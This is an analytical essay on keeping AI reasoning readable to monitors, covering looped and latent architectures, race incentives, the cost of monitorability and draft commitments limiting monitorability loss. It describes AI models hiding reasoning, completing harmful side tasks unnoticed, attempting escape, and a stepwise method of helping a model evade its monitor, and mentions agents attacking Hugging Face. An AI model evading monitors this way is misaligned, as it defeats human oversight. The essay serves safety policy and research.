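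Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Astra is hard to monitor*, argues that developers racing each other will tend to give up too much readable reasoning. Readable reasoning helps a developer catch faults in its own model, but it also protects everyone the model could harm, so the developer receives only part of the benefit. He doubts that developers will stay with shallow loops if deeper ones work better, unless they make explicit commitments.

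A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a race could start. Two developers each decide whether to adopt a deep loop. A developer that loops alone gains an advantage g, and its rival loses the same amount, but the advantage disappears if both loop. Each developer that loops also loses monitorability, which costs it p and the other developer q. Whatever the rival does, looping changes a developer's own result by

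g − p

If g is 3 and both p and q are 2, each developer gains 1 by looping, so both loop, and each ends up 4 worse off than if neither had. An agreement not to loop would help both. If p were 4, neither would want to loop, so they would not need an agreement.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Greenblatt drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 for companies to avoid more opaque models, and that Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one by August.

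OpenAI said it agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, welcomes the response but points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere. The statement also doesn't commit OpenAI to give up any particular development while it waits for the rest of the industry.

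The best objection to the letter is that its rule is too broad. Better pretraining also makes models less dependent on written reasoning, so a company that followed the rule literally might have to stop improving its models. Mowshowitz rejects an absolute rule and says "we talk price". Korbak said in an earlier talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that most policy interventions in this area involve complex trade-offs. He considered some steps clearly good, including developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions about training and deployment. A defender of the letter could answer that a pause is the right response if no other safeguard is ready. Mowshowitz would support a pause if developers lost the ability to monitor effectively while alignment problems continued, but in September he thought it was too early.

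### Small changes within limits

Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind", published three days after Astra's release, and his posts on X together support accepting modest changes in architecture while limiting their possible effects on safety. The essay doesn't discuss loops.

Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations. He says the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure to look acceptable. He attributes the recent decline in readability to causes other than architecture, so on his account a ban on looped architectures would not stop it. He wants developers to scale models only as far as their confidence in safety allows, under mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He says OpenAI would also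 hold back on its own where necessary. This approach would restrict unsafe results while leaving developers some freedom over design.

He also argues against stopping altogether, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI, and he sees a narrow window for using the best models to secure critical computer systems. But he warns against treating this as an excuse for recklessness. He thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

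*The Specter Of Neuralese* argues on technical grounds that a modest amount of looping is tolerable. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers has to write intermediate steps as text nine times before it finishes, which gives a monitor nine chances to notice the plan. Looping the layers ten times would remove those chances, but so would building a model with 1,000 layers. Nobody objected when OpenAI went from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, so a similar increase through looping should be no more alarming.

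The argument is sound as far as depth goes, but even a modest increase in depth means that reasoning passes through text less often. With 200 effective layers, the same plan would do so only four times. Two rough estimates in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggest that how much this matters depends on what one measures. In one, a 1.3-fold increase in layers doubled a model's no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, twice as many layers would make the horizon about six times as long. In the other, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which it tries to complete a harmful side task unnoticed. Doubling depth could therefore greatly increase unwritten reasoning but have only a small effect on evasion. The first estimate comes from experiments with several confounding factors,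 and added loops may have a different effect from added layers.

Another objection is that Astra may be deeper than the comparison implies. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which models traced the values of variables through lines of code without writing any reasoning. Astra's horizon was roughly four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's, which is surprising for a model whose depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This proves nothing by itself, since the result could come from better training or from a loop that passes attention vectors from late layers to earlier ones on the next token.

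The position is also hard to assess without a number, because almost anyone can accept "small" changes under their own definition of "small". OpenAI has promised a limit on further loss but has not specified it.

### Building safety on something else

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on X that written reasoning was always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety. He called strategies that depend on it "definitely doomed", although he considered the effort to protect it worthwhile. He thought work on making models understandable should go far beyond the chain of thought.

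Reasoning may become less readable even if no developer adopts a looped architecture or trains a model to make its written reasoning look harmless. OpenAI found that larger models were generally harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability, and later that better pretraining increased unwritten reasoning. If readability does decline this way, a safety strategy that depends on it will fail sooner or later, and the written reasoning could meanwhile give developers false confidence. Pachocki describes a related danger, in which heavy training on hard goals teaches a model to distort well-meaning reasoning until it justifies what the model is disposed to do. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

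Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that there is no reason to break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. He also disputed that the approach was unsound, because researchers can measure how well it works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and said losing it would be a major tragedy.

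Shavit has the stronger argument on whether developers should give up readable reasoning now. Achiam gives good reasons not to rely on written reasoning alone, but they don't show that developers should give up any of it yet. Achiam's warning still applies to a company that treats written reasoning as its main safeguard. Mowshowitz wants to preserve readable reasoning, but thinks giving it up would be a smaller mistake than depending entirely on its survival.

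The weakest argument against written reasoning is that future models will write too fast for anyone to monitor, perhaps 10,000 tokens per second. AI monitors already do most of the reading, and they could speed up too.

### Vectors that hold a whole thought

One argument for latent models is that written reasoning is likely to become unreadable anyway. Training a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and words in the written reasoning may then lose their usual meaning. To understand a single thought, an overseer would have to work out how a large number of these words depend on one another.

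A continuous-thought model could avoid some of this. Its vectors differ from the tokens in its answers, so training on the answers might affect the vectors less. A single vector might also hold a thought that would otherwise take several sentences. If researchers could translate the vector, they might learn more from it than from drifting text. They could further separate thinking from answering by giving each its own parameters.

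The argument is weakest in assuming that the vectors can be translated into readable ideas. A vector that holds a whole thought may also hold several others, and no training method guarantees one complete idea per vector. Even with that guarantee, translation might be unreliable, because researchers cannot yet reliably read the vectors in which ordinary models do most of their computation. Existing tools have worked best on small models doing arithmetic, as the experiments with Coconut and CODI showed. The argument also compares a future in which text no longer reveals a model's reasoning with one in which interpretability has succeeded, and neither has happened yet.

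Looped models offer a more practical version. If a developer trains a model so that it can stop after any number of loops, the state after each loop has to be close to something the model could write. A monitor could then read a provisional token after every loop. In the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, one reader reports that Ouro-2.6B gave the same token after every loop more than 95% of the time, so a monitor could concentrate on the cases where the token changed. But many of those changes were only in phrasing, and the monitor couldn't tell from a changed token why it had changed. Another reader, who had worked with Huginn, still considered these readings much worse than a chain of thought because they are single tokens rather than connected sentences.

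Text also has an advantage when a developer has to convince other people. As Mowshowitz points out, someone without technical training can read a model's notes and see a plan in them. With a translated vector, that person would first have to trust the translator.

### The price of staying readable

A developer that wants more readable reasoning can choose a smaller model and let it write for longer. OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher reasoning effort could score about as well on science, mathematics and programming as a larger one at low effort, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computation, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

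How much more depends on the models. The prices and token counts below are invented.

| Per task | Large model, low effort | Smaller model, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $40 | $10 |
| Cost of writing | $0.080 | $0.120 |
| Cost of monitoring, at $1 per million tokens | $0.002 | $0.012 |
| Total | $0.082 | $0.132 |

The more readable option costs five cents (61%) more per task, or $50,000 more per million tasks. It would be cheaper if the smaller model needed fewer than about 7,500 tokens. It may also be slower. If the large model writes 50 tokens per second and the smaller one 150, the user waits 80 seconds for the smaller model instead of 40 for the large one.

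The developer could instead spend the extra five cents on letting the large model write about 3,200 tokens. OpenAI found that a larger model given more computation in this way performed slightly better than the smaller model but was less monitorable. The tax therefore includes some lost ability as well as money.

A developer could use the smaller model only for tasks where misconduct would do the most damage. If those were a tenth of its tasks, its average cost would rise by only 6%. But the developer would have to know in advance which tasks are dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which a developer might not have considered dangerous.

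Spending more to use a smaller model instead of a large one works when the large model would be running below its full effort. On the hardest tasks, there may be no smaller model that can match it, and keeping the reasoning readable would then mean giving up the result. OpenAI also tested the models on the kinds of task they had been trained on, so the trade-off may be different on other kinds.

Avoiding a loop has a different drawback, a loss of efficiency. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. One reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a paper about the looped model Loopie to estimate a speed gain of about 30%, which the reader calls useful but "not world-changing". If the gain is similar at frontier scale, a developer could afford to give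 it up, though competitors would notice the difference in cost.

### Where the positions part

The disagreements come down to four predictions, and the available evidence is better for some than for others.

It is unclear how soon monitoring of written reasoning will stop working. Mowshowitz wrote in September that, if greater capability alone caused the decline in GPT-6.2 Astra, such monitoring was unlikely to survive another year without active improvement. Pachocki considers the problems "not necessarily insurmountable". Astra's results point to a continuing decline, though Mowshowitz notes that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both reasoning and actions. Monitoring will probably fail gradually, starting with misconduct that takes little reasoning. Even someone who agrees with Achiam about the long run can therefore have good reason to protect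 readable reasoning for now.

Opinions on substitutes for readable reasoning differ, even within OpenAI. An employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, tools for reading a model's internals would match or beat chain-of-thought monitoring in every respect. Greenblatt doubted this, and warned that the tools could beat it only because written reasoning had lost its value. Pachocki, also at OpenAI, hopes to combine text with monitors that can read the model's internals. No published tool has yet replaced text for a large model that reasons mostly in vectors, so a developer that gives up readability now is relying on research that may not succeed.

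Whether one developer's restraint affects the others depends largely on how much a developer loses when it cannot monitor its own model (p in the example above). Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. Mowshowitz thinks this will also be true for irresponsible ones, because few people would use a powerful system they could not trust, but he fears it may happen too late. Nathan Calvin warned that other companies would probably discover the technique and might value efficiency more. Public pressure has had some effect: Pachocki gave a figure for Astra's depth about four hours after the press report. But a norm that depends on leaks and posts is unreliable. Dean W. Ball compared the episode to arguing about a company's finances on social media without audited accounts, and called for legislation to establish independent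 audits.

It is unclear whether accepting models with a few loops would lead to models with many. Loops are easy to add, and a developer may be able to save computation by training with few of them and then run the model with more. Yet larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32 in training, while Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. *The Specter Of Neuralese* adds that each loop uses computation that the model could use to write more tokens, so looping without limit would be a poor use of a fixed amount of computation. Replacing the text altogether would also face the training problems that have held back continuous thought.

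These obstacles make a sudden move to fully hidden reasoning less likely, but they could weaken as training methods improve. If Astra does use a loop, outsiders could judge the risk better if they knew how many loops OpenAI used in training as well as how many the model runs now, because a model trained with many loops could easily run more of them later.

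## Writing a commitment that says how much loss is acceptable

OpenAI has promised to accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that the company did not explain how it might define that limit. A usable commitment sets the limit before anyone knows which models will come close to it.

### The parts of a commitment

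| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Which models the rule applies to | Every near-frontier model, including internal prototypes |
| Baseline | What the developer compares a new model with | A named model with a public design |
| Measure | How anyone would notice a loss | Opaque serial depth before training, a monitorability score afterwards |
| Threshold | How much loss is too much | Twice the baseline's depth |
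| Evidence for an exception | What would justify going over the threshold | Small models with and without a loop that are equally easy to monitor |
| Who decides | Who can grant an exception | A board committee, after an outside evaluator has given an opinion |
| Consequence of a breach | What the developer then has to do | Withdraw the model from use |
| Revision | When and how the rule can change | Once a year, with reasons published |

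Who decides matters most when a finished model is waiting for release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, company leadership has the final say on safeguards, and a board committee oversees its decisions. Leadership is also responsible for releasing products, so it has a reason to grant exceptions. A stricter rule would require the committee's approval before an exception takes effect.

The consequence has to be one the developer can bear. If the only choices are to scrap an expensive model or ignore the rule, the developer will be tempted to ignore it. A commitment can instead start with a smaller step, such as withholding tool access from the model until its score recovers.

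### Five forms

| Form | When the developer can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on latent recurrence | When someone proposes a design | Forbids modest loops and allows very deep ordinary models |
| Depth cap tied to a fixed reference model | Before training | Misses losses that come from training |
| No net loss of measured monitorability | Once a model can carry out tasks | Comes late and depends on noisy tests |
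| Permission if a safety case is met | Mostly after training | Leaves room for argument when the pressure to release is highest |
| Pledge that binds only if rivals join | After enough rivals have joined | May never take effect |

A flat ban is the easiest rule to understand, but it covers too much. One contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion among safety researchers, suggests banning only designs whose serial depth can grow without limit as the model runs, a category the contributor thinks a rule could define mathematically. This ban would allow a model that loops twice but not one that can feed vectors back indefinitely. However, a developer could get around it by setting a limit of a million continuous thoughts, so the ban would still need its own numerical limit.

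A depth cap states the acceptable loss as a number, and the right number depends on the cap's purpose. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning above an NLS depth of 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A cap of 34,000 would therefore probably allow every model now in use, but a 100-layer model that takes 1,000 continuous thoughts would exceed it more than a hundredfold. This loose cap is enough to prevent a sudden move to hidden reasoning. A cap that also restrains modest loops has to be much tighter, and small differences in how depth is counted can then determine whether a model complies.

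A rule against any net loss of monitorability comes closest to what people care about, but the developer needs to allow for chance. If two models are equally easy to monitor, random variation will give the newer one a lower score about half the time. Suppose each score has a standard error (a typical chance deviation) of 0.02. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028

With an allowed drop of 0.05, fewer than one in 20 unchanged models would fail.

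The word "net" is also a problem, because gains on some tests can offset a large loss on another in the average. Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, partly because Astra hid a leak less skilfully. A developer should therefore limit the loss on each test as well as the average.

The choice of unit also affects which increase looks larger. According to figures in Financial Express, CoT controllability rose about three times as many percentage points from Sol to Astra as from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol. In relative terms the earlier increase was larger, by a factor of 9.5 compared with 3.8. A rule that allowed no increase would have stopped Sol, well before there were concerns about Astra's architecture.

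The last form responds to the fear that a developer who holds back alone will lose ground. In the earlier example of two developers choosing whether to loop, a pledge that binds only if both sign puts the first signatory at no disadvantage, and both do better once it takes effect. But such a pledge is weak because one refusal leaves everyone free. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, examines how policy could help. In a post about that report, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the three is undecided but guesses that written reasoning is worth preserving, despite a real risk of backfire. The post calls for research into how much efficiency developers would gain from neuralese, because that affects whether coordination is feasible.

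A conditional pledge works better when added to an unconditional one. A developer could accept a loose depth cap immediately and promise to adopt a tighter one once, say, three of four named rivals have accepted the tighter cap. It should also set a date by which it will report who has joined, so that it doesn't wait for others indefinitely.

### The safety case and its two conditions

The simplest safety case is that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Schulz expects this argument to fail as models improve. For models that reason in writing, his October 2025 roadmap proposes arguing instead that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor catches that reasoning.

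For a model that might copy itself to an outside server, the developer would first test whether it could do so with its written reasoning switched off. The developer would then allow written reasoning, have the model try to escape unnoticed, and count the attempts the monitor misses. Schulz's conditions do not require the text to be a faithful account of everything the model computes, and they allow the model to reason in its vectors about harmless tasks. They could therefore permit a looped model that a ban would forbid.

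A third route is to replace the text with something else that a monitor can read. Schulz includes designs such as Coconut, provided someone can translate their vectors into such a form. A commitment should accept a translation only after the translation tool has passed checks on a large model that reasons mostly without text, and no published tool has done so.

A simple calculation shows how the routes fit together. Suppose the model can attempt a dangerous task either with or without writing out its reasoning, and chooses the better way. Its chance of succeeding unnoticed is then

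risk = the larger of u × mᵤ and w × m_w

Here u is the model's chance of success without writing, w is its chance with writing, and mᵤ and m_w are the shares of successes that the monitor misses in each case. If the monitor can neither read the vectors nor recognise the act itself, mᵤ is 100%. The figures below are invented.

| Model | u | mᵤ | w | m_w | Risk per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
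| Ordinary | 1% | 100% | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Deeply looped | 20% | 100% | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Deeply looped, with a tool that reads the vectors | 20% | 10% | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The monitor reads text equally well in all three rows, so testing only the written reasoning would miss the increase in the second row. The developer also can't prove that u is zero. If the model fails in every one of 300 independent attempts, the developer can only rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, provided the attempts reflect the model's full ability.

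The second condition raises the question of how much help the model should get in evading the monitor. Schulz recommends a method by Emmons and colleagues, who increased the help in steps. They explained the monitoring to the model, suggested ways to hide its reasoning, gave it private space to plan, and used software to search for better strategies. Finally, they trained it against the monitor until it evaded the monitor completely.

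Schulz argues that the test for a widely used model must include every kind of help a prompt could provide, because the model will probably come across published descriptions of these methods. He would allow a weaker test if the developer monitors the model only before release, to check for harmful tendencies. For training against the monitor, the developer would have to estimate whether the model's real training created comparable pressure, which nobody can yet do rigorously.

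### How OpenAI's September text treats monitorability

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 are meant to become part of such safety cases, but they focus on training. The Indian Express reports that they call for monitoring that catches as much misaligned behaviour as possible during training, an alert that can automatically pause the run, and records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. Two measures protect monitoring more directly: the rule that graders must not see the reasoning, and the blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests.

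In that account, the guidelines protect written reasoning from one known source of damage but set no minimum for how readable it must be. A developer could follow them and still train a model that writes very little. They also apply only to reinforcement learning, whereas Schulz's conditions concern what a model could do in deployment. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify these practices, which could add such a minimum.

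Such a framework would also have to settle whether better alignment may make up for worse monitoring. The Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, calls the model's alignment the main way to avoid harm in wide external use and says there is no substitute for it. On this view, a developer could accept a model with less readable reasoning if it behaved better. But a commitment should count only evidence of good behaviour that a loss of readability could not have made look better, such as a check of what the model did.

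### Results or architecture

*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* first proposes replacing rules about design with a test of results. A company could use a model internally only if testers had drawn out the model's full ability and it still failed to complete sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. The monitor trying to catch the sabotage could use any interpretability tool that the company uses in practice. A company that failed the test could improve its monitoring or reverse the change that made the model harder to monitor. The rule would therefore protect written reasoning only while monitoring depended on it.

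A reply in the discussion argues for a rule about architecture, at least while companies compete closely. By the time the model is tested, many people have worked on it and want to ship it, so disagreements about method will tend to be settled in favour of shipping. Repeating a training run is extremely expensive, so the company may prefer a little fine-tuning that appears to fix the problem. The tests also cover only a few known kinds of behaviour.

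The proposer answers that it is easier to get a feature removed once there is clear evidence of harm. But that evidence may arrive too late. According to the reply, a new architecture might make no immediate difference but cause unwritten reasoning to improve faster with each generation. If the no-CoT time horizon had doubled with each model and now tripled, the first new model would be at only 1.5 times the old trend, which might look like ordinary variation. The fourth would be at 1.5⁴, or about five, times the old trend, and by then the company might depend on the design.

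This is a good reason to combine the two rules, as the reply also suggests. A depth cap can stop an extreme design before anyone has invested in it, and a test of results can detect losses that depth doesn't measure. The rules would probably conflict most often over modest loops, where the evidence is weakest.

### A sample clause

The following example clause combines a depth cap with a limit on measured loss. All its numbers are invented. The reference model is an ordinary transformer with 100 layers and a public design.

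1. This rule covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, whether or not we plan to release it.
2. Before training, we calculate the model's opaque serial depth at the highest settings we will allow, and divide it by the depth of the reference model.
3. If the result is 1.5 or less, we may train the model. If it is above 1.5 but no more than 5, we first train small models with and without the new feature, and continue only if the feature lowers their monitorability score by no more than 0.03. If it is above 5, we run only small experiments until an outside evaluator has validated a substitute for written reasoning.
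4. After training, the model's monitorability score may be at most 0.05 below a fixed baseline of 0.80 on average, and at most 0.10 below the baseline on any single test.
5. Only the board's safety committee may grant an exception, after it has published the evaluator's opinion.
6. If a model breaches a limit, we withdraw it within 48 hours from all uses except safety testing.
7. We review the limits once a year. We may tighten them at any time, but we loosen them only after the evaluator has published an opinion.

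With depth taken as the layers in one pass multiplied by the number of loops or continuous thoughts, the third point of the clause gives these results:

| Design | Depth relative to the reference | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, looped twice | 1 | Training may begin |
| 100 layers, looped twice | 2 | Compare small models first |
| 100 layers, 4 continuous thoughts | 4 | Compare small models first |
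| 100 layers, 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 | Small experiments only |

Suppose the developer chooses the 100-layer model looped twice. Its small models score 0.78 without the loop and 0.76 with it, so the large run may begin. The finished model averages 0.73, which is 0.07 below the baseline, so the developer has to withdraw it. If the model can also run with a single loop, the developer could test that setting. A score of 0.77 would put the model back within the average limit, but it would lose some ability.

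This clause rules out a large run for the model with 1,000 continuous thoughts. Results from small models cannot change that, because small models may not yet have learned to hide anything in their vectors. A validated tool for reading those vectors would lift the restriction, but the developer would still have to meet the fourth point, with the monitor reading the tool's output instead of the text.

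Although the first model has a loop, the clause allows it without any comparison because it writes visible tokens as often as the reference model does. But the first model's depth is 1 only if no late-layer vectors reach earlier layers on later tokens.

### How such clauses fail

The most predictable failure is baseline drift, which occurs when a rule compares each model only with the last. If each release may be k times as deep as the one before, then after n releases the depth can reach

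dₙ = d₀ × kⁿ

where d₀ is the original depth. When each release may double the depth, five releases allow 2⁵ = 32 times. A starting depth of 100 layers becomes 3,200, and no single step breaks the rule. A monitorability limit drifts as well. If each model may lose 0.05, five releases can take a score from 0.80 to 0.55.

The remedy is a fixed baseline. To leave room for ordinary growth, a developer can let the cap rise at a stated rate. If it rose at the historical rate of 1.22 times a year, a cap of 1.5 would reach about 2.5 after two and a half years, enough time for five releases at six-month intervals. That is far below 32, although the rule would still allow a slow loss. For monitorability, OpenAI could use one of its own older models as the baseline, since it has added results from its full test suite to earlier system cards.

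Developers can also game a measure. They might fit more steps into each pass, or fine-tune a model on tasks that resemble the monitorability tests until its score recovers, even though its reasoning on other tasks stays uninformative. An outside evaluator can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them regularly. The developer should report scores from before and after any training meant to repair monitorability, and the evaluator should check whether the repair carries over to other kinds of misconduct.

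Commitments can easily exempt internal models, often through how they define the models covered. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers externally deployed models, but internal ones only in some cases. Yet a model that staff use to write code and run experiments can do serious damage before any customer sees it. A commitment can include such models by defining coverage by capability. It should also allow the evaluator to publish results for internal models, at least in general terms. Under the terms thezvi describes, Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, is not allowed to share results about internal-only models with the public.

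An emergency exception can be reasonable if, for example, defenders urgently need a model that finds security flaws. But if the exception has no limits, a company could call any competitive threat an emergency. The exception should specify the task and who may use the model, expire after perhaps 30 days, and require the company to notify the evaluator immediately. It should cover only the use of an existing model. Training a new one takes too long to help in most emergencies, and an exception for training would let the company adopt a forbidden architecture permanently.

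Some promises fail because nobody outside the developer can check them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that developers disclose four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects problems, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four. A commitment can reduce this problem by stating that the developer has missed the limit if no evaluator has confirmed its figure.

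The evaluator also needs an explicit mandate to check compliance. According to thezvi, OpenAI's first agreements give assessors no access to the company's Slack messages and limit whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

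Even an honest developer can break a commitment without knowing it, as OpenAI did when it exposed some of its models' reasoning to graders. A commitment should therefore require automatic checks during training and an outside review of any lapse, like the one Redwood Research carried out.

### Commitments that developers have made

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* in January 2026. The brief recommends that developers evaluate monitorability, report the results where appropriate, and avoid training written reasoning to "look nice". It also recommends that, all else equal, they prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability tools provide similar insight. This last norm addresses the right design feature and includes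 a condition for changing course, but it sets no threshold for how much loss is acceptable. All else is also rarely equal, since a developer considers a new architecture because it improves something. A company could therefore adopt a deep loop and still claim to have followed the norm.

OpenAI's promise in the Astra system card has a threshold in principle, but it leaves this "limit" undefined. Under the promise, new ways to demonstrate alignment would justify an exception. The baseline is more troubling because the promise concerns "further" degradation. It therefore appears to start from Astra, so the substantial decrease between Sol and Astra would not count. OpenAI could avoid this baseline drift by measuring the loss from Sol or an earlier model.

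In October, OpenAI expressed support for an industry-wide commitment. Its position resembles the pledge that depends on rivals, but has no limit, date or list of rivals.

OpenAI went further on 18 November with the staged safety reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The reviews cover research as well as internal and external use, so a model is not exempt just because it is only used internally. A model that fails a review cannot advance, and OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as one it has held back.

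The process is weaker on the threshold and on who decides. Strong sandboxing or good alignment results could outweigh a large loss of monitorability, and OpenAI itself judges whether they do. OpenAI says its advisory group "may" review the decision and the board's committee may oversee it, but doesn't guarantee either.

These reviews would be a good place to add a firm limit. OpenAI could choose an older model as a permanent baseline, state the largest drop it will accept on each test, and require the committee's approval for any larger drop. It would also need a separate depth limit that applies before pretraining.
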